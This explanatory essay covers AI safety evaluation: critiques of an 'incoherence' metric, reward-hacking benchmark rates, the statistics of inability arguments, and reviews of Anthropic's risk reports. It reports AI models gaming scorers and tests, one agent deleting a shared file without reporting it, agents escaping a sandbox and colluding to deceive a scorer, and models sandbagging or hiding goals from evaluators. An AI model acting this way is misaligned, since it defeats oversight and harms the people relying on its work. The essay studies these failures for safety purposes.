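The measure was renamed because of a deeper complaint, that it has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error would come from variance, so the measure would rate it as highly incoherent, but it would hardly ever fail, and nobody should find that incoherence reassuring. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

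Another commenter pointed out that acting randomly is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker, where a predictable player is easy to beat. This is a good reason not to apply the measure to games or creative writing. The objection matters less for the study's main results, because a multiple-choice question has a fixed right answer, and varying randomly can't be better than always giving it.

David Johnston, who defended the study in the comments, argued that variance in a model's failures might still be evidence about its goals. A system that was very good at pursuing the wrong goal would usually know its best option and choose it every time, so its failures would be consistent. If capable models fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that they are confused rather than skillfully pursuing a wrong goal, although Johnston considered it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

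The argument works for systems that don't try to hide their goals. RobertM replied that a deceptive system would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. It would give the right answers in tests, so its hidden goal would add nothing to the measured error. If its remaining errors were honest mistakes, it would score as highly incoherent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits what they can measure about hidden goals.

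The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems consistently optimize one fixed goal. RobertM's post responds that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare. Developers train their systems rather than picking them at random, and they put great effort into training models to pursue difficult tasks for hours. The theoretical argument shows that coherence needs a source, but training is an obvious one.

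### Long reasoning and hard questions

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the main result might reflect difficulty rather than length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split each question's attempts at the median length. The longer half had noticeably higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

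Another LessWrong critic thought this control was insufficient. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a longer one can make a case for more. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering.

In another experiment in the paper, Hägele and colleagues used the developers' own settings to make models reason for longer, which comes closer to changing length alone. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused incoherence, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, an unusually long attempt is a sign that the model is already struggling. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the setting might also make a model check its work more, as they suggest. Still, the main result doesn't show that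 cutting a model's reasoning short would make it more consistent.

Another critic argued that "incoherence" lumps together three failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may never look for a fact it needed and could have found with one search. Or it may have all the information it needs and still weigh it wrongly. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the rise in incoherence with length, because only that problem should get worse as the text grows.

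Researchers could test for the cause of a failure by repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision, or prompting the agent to look for more information, and seeing which failures disappear. The cause matters because a developer can fix forgetting with better memory, whereas an agent with badly weighted values needs different training. Two of these failures could also be entirely consistent. For example, an agent that never checks whether anybody is using a file before deleting it will make that mistake every time.

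### Failures that training rewards

Hägele and colleagues expected one kind of consistent failure to remain a serious problem. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = (average behavior − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

As models improve, they get better at what their training rewards, so the first part of the error should shrink. The second part won't shrink, since it comes from developers rewarding the wrong thing. The team believes the second part was negligible in the tasks they used, where the right answer was clear, but they expect it to dominate the error in highly capable models if developers reward the wrong thing.

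Reward hacking is the best-documented example. It means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check a program. The company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for leading models at the start of December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

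| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates are uncertain (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences near the top of the table mean little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, and some of the most capable models reward hack least, which suggests that reward hacking isn't an unavoidable result of capability. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

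Even the low rates could cause frequent problems. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

### Whether reward hacking is consistent

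An average cheating rate doesn't show how consistent a model is. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have cheated on every attempt in about 63% of the scenarios and never in the others, which would give it an error-incoherence of zero. It could also have cheated on about 63% of the attempts in every scenario, which would give it an error-incoherence of 37%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same two patterns would give 0% and 99%. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which should make it possible to tell these patterns apart.

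Yet even at 99%, the failures would all be shortcuts to a higher score or an apparently finished task, whereas ordinary mistakes mostly lower the score. Chance may determine when a model cheats but not what it is trying to achieve by cheating. Error-incoherence measures only how random the timing is, so it can classify a failure as random even though the model's behavior served a clear purpose.

Models' written reasoning supports this. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A written rationale may not be the real cause of what a model does, but a model that explains its exploit before using it is not making a random error. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from this year as looking deliberate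 and premeditated, though it relies partly on Thaman's figure, so the two reports are not entirely independent.

The effect of instructions on cheating is also hard to explain by chance. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes when the prompt didn't forbid it. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Such instructions do little to prevent accidental errors, so the models could probably have avoided most of the cheating. Even under the strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed.

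Training appears to be an important source of reward hacking. Thaman compared two closely related DeepSeek models and found much more of it in the one whose training relied more heavily on rewards. In another experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on programming problems and left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that checked its answers. In every run they observed, the model learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps, and then used it 79% of the time. The failure was systematic because the same incentive produced it in each of these runs, even though the model didn't cheat on every attempt.

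Developers can remove some of these incentives. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. If so, low rates on Gray Swan's scenarios may not carry over to harder work. Hägele and colleagues also found the most variable errors on harder work, so hard tasks could produce more of both kinds of failure.

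An incident in July 2026 showed how serious consistent failures can be. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Individual agents may well have made many random errors, but together they pursued a high score for long enough to harm an outside company, whatever share of their errors came from variance.

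Sohl-Dickstein had hoped that incoherent failures would at least be easy to notice, because they would appear at every stage of development. They are also easier to correct. Suppose an agent cheats on 0.8% of its attempts, independently each time, and a developer runs it three times on each task and accepts the majority result. The majority would cheat on only about one in 5,000 tasks. If the agent cheated on 62.8% of its attempts, the majority would cheat on 69% of tasks, which is worse than a single attempt. In either case, the vote would not restore a file that one of the attempts had already deleted.

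## Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Developers would like to show that their models couldn't cause the worst harms even if they tried. In an inability argument, a developer argues that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. If the argument works, nobody has to know what the system is trying to do or who is using it.

Most wrong claims about what AI can't do, such as Dreyfus's doubts about chess programs, hurt only the reputations of the people who make them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't hack into a bank may release it without the safeguards it needs. Because a model could still succeed after any number of failed attempts, the developer has to decide how many failures are enough to accept that conclusion.

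### The steps of the argument

A full inability argument has five steps:

1. Name a harm. For example, a model might steal a large sum by breaking into a bank's payment system.
2. Work out which capabilities the harm requires. The model would have to find a flaw in the bank's software, exploit it, avoid notice and move the money out of the bank's reach.
3. Test the model on stand-in tasks. Testers can't let it loose on a real bank, so they build a copy of a bank's network and plant flaws in it.
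4. Elicit hard. Testers switch off the model's refusals, give it good tools and plenty of computation, and perhaps train it on similar tasks.
5. Leave a margin for later improvement. The model should fail by enough that better tools wouldn't let it succeed before the next round of tests.

Listing the capabilities a task requires can save testers a lot of work. If stealing money from a bank requires four capabilities, testers only have to show that the model lacks one of them. But a model that can't exploit a software flaw might still persuade a clerk to make the transfer, so failing at hacking wouldn't rule out the theft. Testers can rule out only the routes they have thought of, and there may be others.

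The stand-in task should be easier than the real one, so that a model that fails it would also fail the real task. This inference is less reliable for a jagged system than for a person, because a task that people find easier may be harder for the model. For example, a model might misread a diagram of a practice network but handle a real network well when exploring it through text commands.

Testers switch off refusals because a model that declines to help may still be able to. If they left refusals on, they would be testing the safeguard, which somebody might later get past with different wording.

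### What 300 failures can show

Suppose that testers run 300 independent trials and the model fails every one. If its chance of success on each trial is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after *n* failures and no successes is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

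A rate of 1% sounds low, but it would still allow about 10,000 successes in a million uses. Lower rates are very hard to detect with 300 trials:

| True success rate | Chance that 300 trials include no success | Average successes in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 10 |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 300 trials, and so pass the test, about three times out of four. Testers would need about three million failures in a row to lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million, which would cost $30 million at $10 a trial. A single success in 300 trials would raise the bound only from 1.0% to 1.6%, but it would show that the model can do the task.

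An attacker who can recognize a success and try again can turn a small chance into a large one. With a success rate of 0.5%, which is well inside the bound, 500 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. A bank would probably notice 500 attempted break-ins, but it wouldn't notice somebody trying 500 versions of an attack on their own copy of the software.

### Why real trials show less

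The 1% bound assumes independent trials, but testers often run the same task several times. Suppose that the 300 trials are 30 tasks with ten attempts at each. If all ten attempts at a task always turn out the same way, the testers have learned only as much as they would from 30 trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%. Usually the attempts agree only partly. Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from one household, and they estimate the effective number of trials as

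*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten attempts and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55, and the bound is roughly 5%. In the worst case, one fault spoils all 300 trials, such as a missing tool that the task requires. They then count as a single trial, and the bound is 95%, which is useless.

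The trials may also be unlike real use. Suppose that 1% of a million uses come from people who know a technique that works half the time. They will succeed about 5,000 times. If the testers don't know the technique, they could run a million trials and never see a success. More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct the error that comes from differences between the trials and real use.

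Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a research post in which Anthropic says that test results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Anthropic adds that single-prompt tests can miss what happens in longer conversations, where people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

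Realistic tests can be dangerous. Three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Ryan reports that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that gave models internet access. That was a sensible precaution, but a model without internet access has fewer options than the same model has when customers use it. Failing a task in the restricted setting is therefore weaker evidence that the model can't do it, and developers who rely on such failures need a larger safety margin.

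Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns models may recognize tests or deliberately underperform on them.

### The gap between tested and achievable performance

Even honest, well-designed trials measure only what the testers managed to get the model to do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and what someone else could get it to do. On the ConceptARC puzzles, for example, o3's success rate rose about fivefold once it could run Python. Testers could easily miss a similar gain on a dangerous task. A model with a success rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of failing every one of 300 trials, and a fivefold improvement would raise its success rate to 1%.

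Further training can make a larger difference. Anyone who tested the Go adversary just after KataGo had been trained on rings would have concluded that the adversary could no longer win. After more training, the adversary won almost half of its games against a later version of KataGo.

These examples don't give testers a standard factor for multiplying a low score to find the true ceiling, because the first gain was fivefold and the second started from almost nothing. Testers have to try to raise the score themselves, and how far they should go depends on whom they are worried about. A customer can write prompts and build tools around a model. Somebody who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also retrain it. A developer can't take back weights it has published, so the margin for those models has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

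### What the International AI Safety Report found

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the nearest thing to an official assessment of these problems. More than 100 experts advised on it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations, but it doesn't necessarily represent any government's view.

Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Much of the recent improvement came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation to produce an answer. This means a model's abilities can grow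 without anyone training a new model.

Weaknesses like these are a poor basis for a safety argument. In February, somebody might have argued that agents couldn't carry out a long attack because they couldn't recover from their own errors. The long Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents produced in September undermined that argument. The weakness may still exist in some agents and some kinds of work, but a developer could no longer assume it would stop a long attack.

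Bengio and colleagues also concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. One reason is that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. When a model reaches the goal through a loophole, the result doesn't show whether it can do the task, so the testers have to repair the test and start again.

Inability arguments had already become difficult to make for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The companies had not shown that the models could do this, but they acted as if they could. This is reasonable when wrongly ruling out a capability would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But the safety of those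 models now depends on whether the safeguards work.

Testing just before release can also come too late to prevent harm from internal use, because developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before they release it, if they release it at all. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and generate training data.

### Anthropic's case for low risk

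The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) mainly covers two models, Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, which is slightly less reassuring than its earlier ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible", and the rating was still "very low" in February 2026.

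Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Other claims are about the models' aims. For instance, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. Further claims are about safeguards such as monitoring, and one is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. The bank example needed the same assumption, that nobody had overlooked the clerk.

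Anthropic gives four arguments that this kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", though it thinks each one alone supports no more than "unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training that these particular models received, and tests of their alignment. Together the arguments can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they share a blind spot. If a model did have this kind of misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

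Anthropic also names several ways in which the assessment could be wrong. Two of them affect the inability claim directly: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. (The document includes a review by Claude too, which readers can hardly count as an independent opinion.)

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

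It matters a great deal which part of the argument keeps the estimated risk low. Suppose a catastrophe requires that the model has the necessary capabilities, that it has an undetected misalignment, and that the safeguards fail. If each has an independent 10% chance, the overall chance is 0.1%. If the first figure is right but the other two are really 50%, the overall chance is 2.5%, and it rises to 25% when a later model has the capabilities. (These numbers are illustrative and were not used by Anthropic or METR.) The three are probably not independent, because a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe should also be better at getting past the safeguards.

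Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This weakens the support for the conclusion that the risk is low, even if that conclusion is true. If a method returned "low" 95% of the time when the risk was low and 60% of the time when it was high, somebody who started out undecided should be only 61% sure that the risk was low after seeing that result. If the method returned "low" just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the same person could be 95% sure.

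Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

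Anthropic does not seem to have answered the review publicly, but five days before the review appeared, the company announced a change that addresses part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't publish all of the evidence itself, because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. It wants outside evaluators to study the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions.

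Deeper access should produce better reviews, but other people still can't check them against the evidence. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra also pointed out that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. METR would not have known about the weaker monitoring without private access, but the public still can't see the withheld examples that changed its mind.

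### How long a margin lasts

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on staff surveys, which are hard to calibrate, and its argument missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research a lot without fully automating it.

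By August Anthropic had a new threshold, which does cover partial automation. The threshold is reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic believed its models had not reached this threshold, but was less confident than before.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so the scores alone can't show whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

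The same study shows why staff surveys are hard to calibrate. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet progress was only about twice as fast. The two figures would be compatible under Amdahl's law if AI couldn't speed up roughly half of the work. The employees may also have overestimated how much the model helped them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning line. Anthropic may therefore have been wrong to say that they had not. The mistake would have done little damage, because the company had drawn the line well short of the point at which it expected a catastrophe. But a developer that has crossed the line without noticing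 has less of that safety margin left than it thinks.

Faster progress also uses up a safety margin sooner. A margin that allows for a year of progress at the old rate lasts 12/1.9, or about six months, at the new one. The range is four to eight months under METR's confidence interval. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a margin that once covered several reports might now barely last until the next. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. By November 5, when METR published its conclusions about the July models, Anthropic had already finished training two newer ones.
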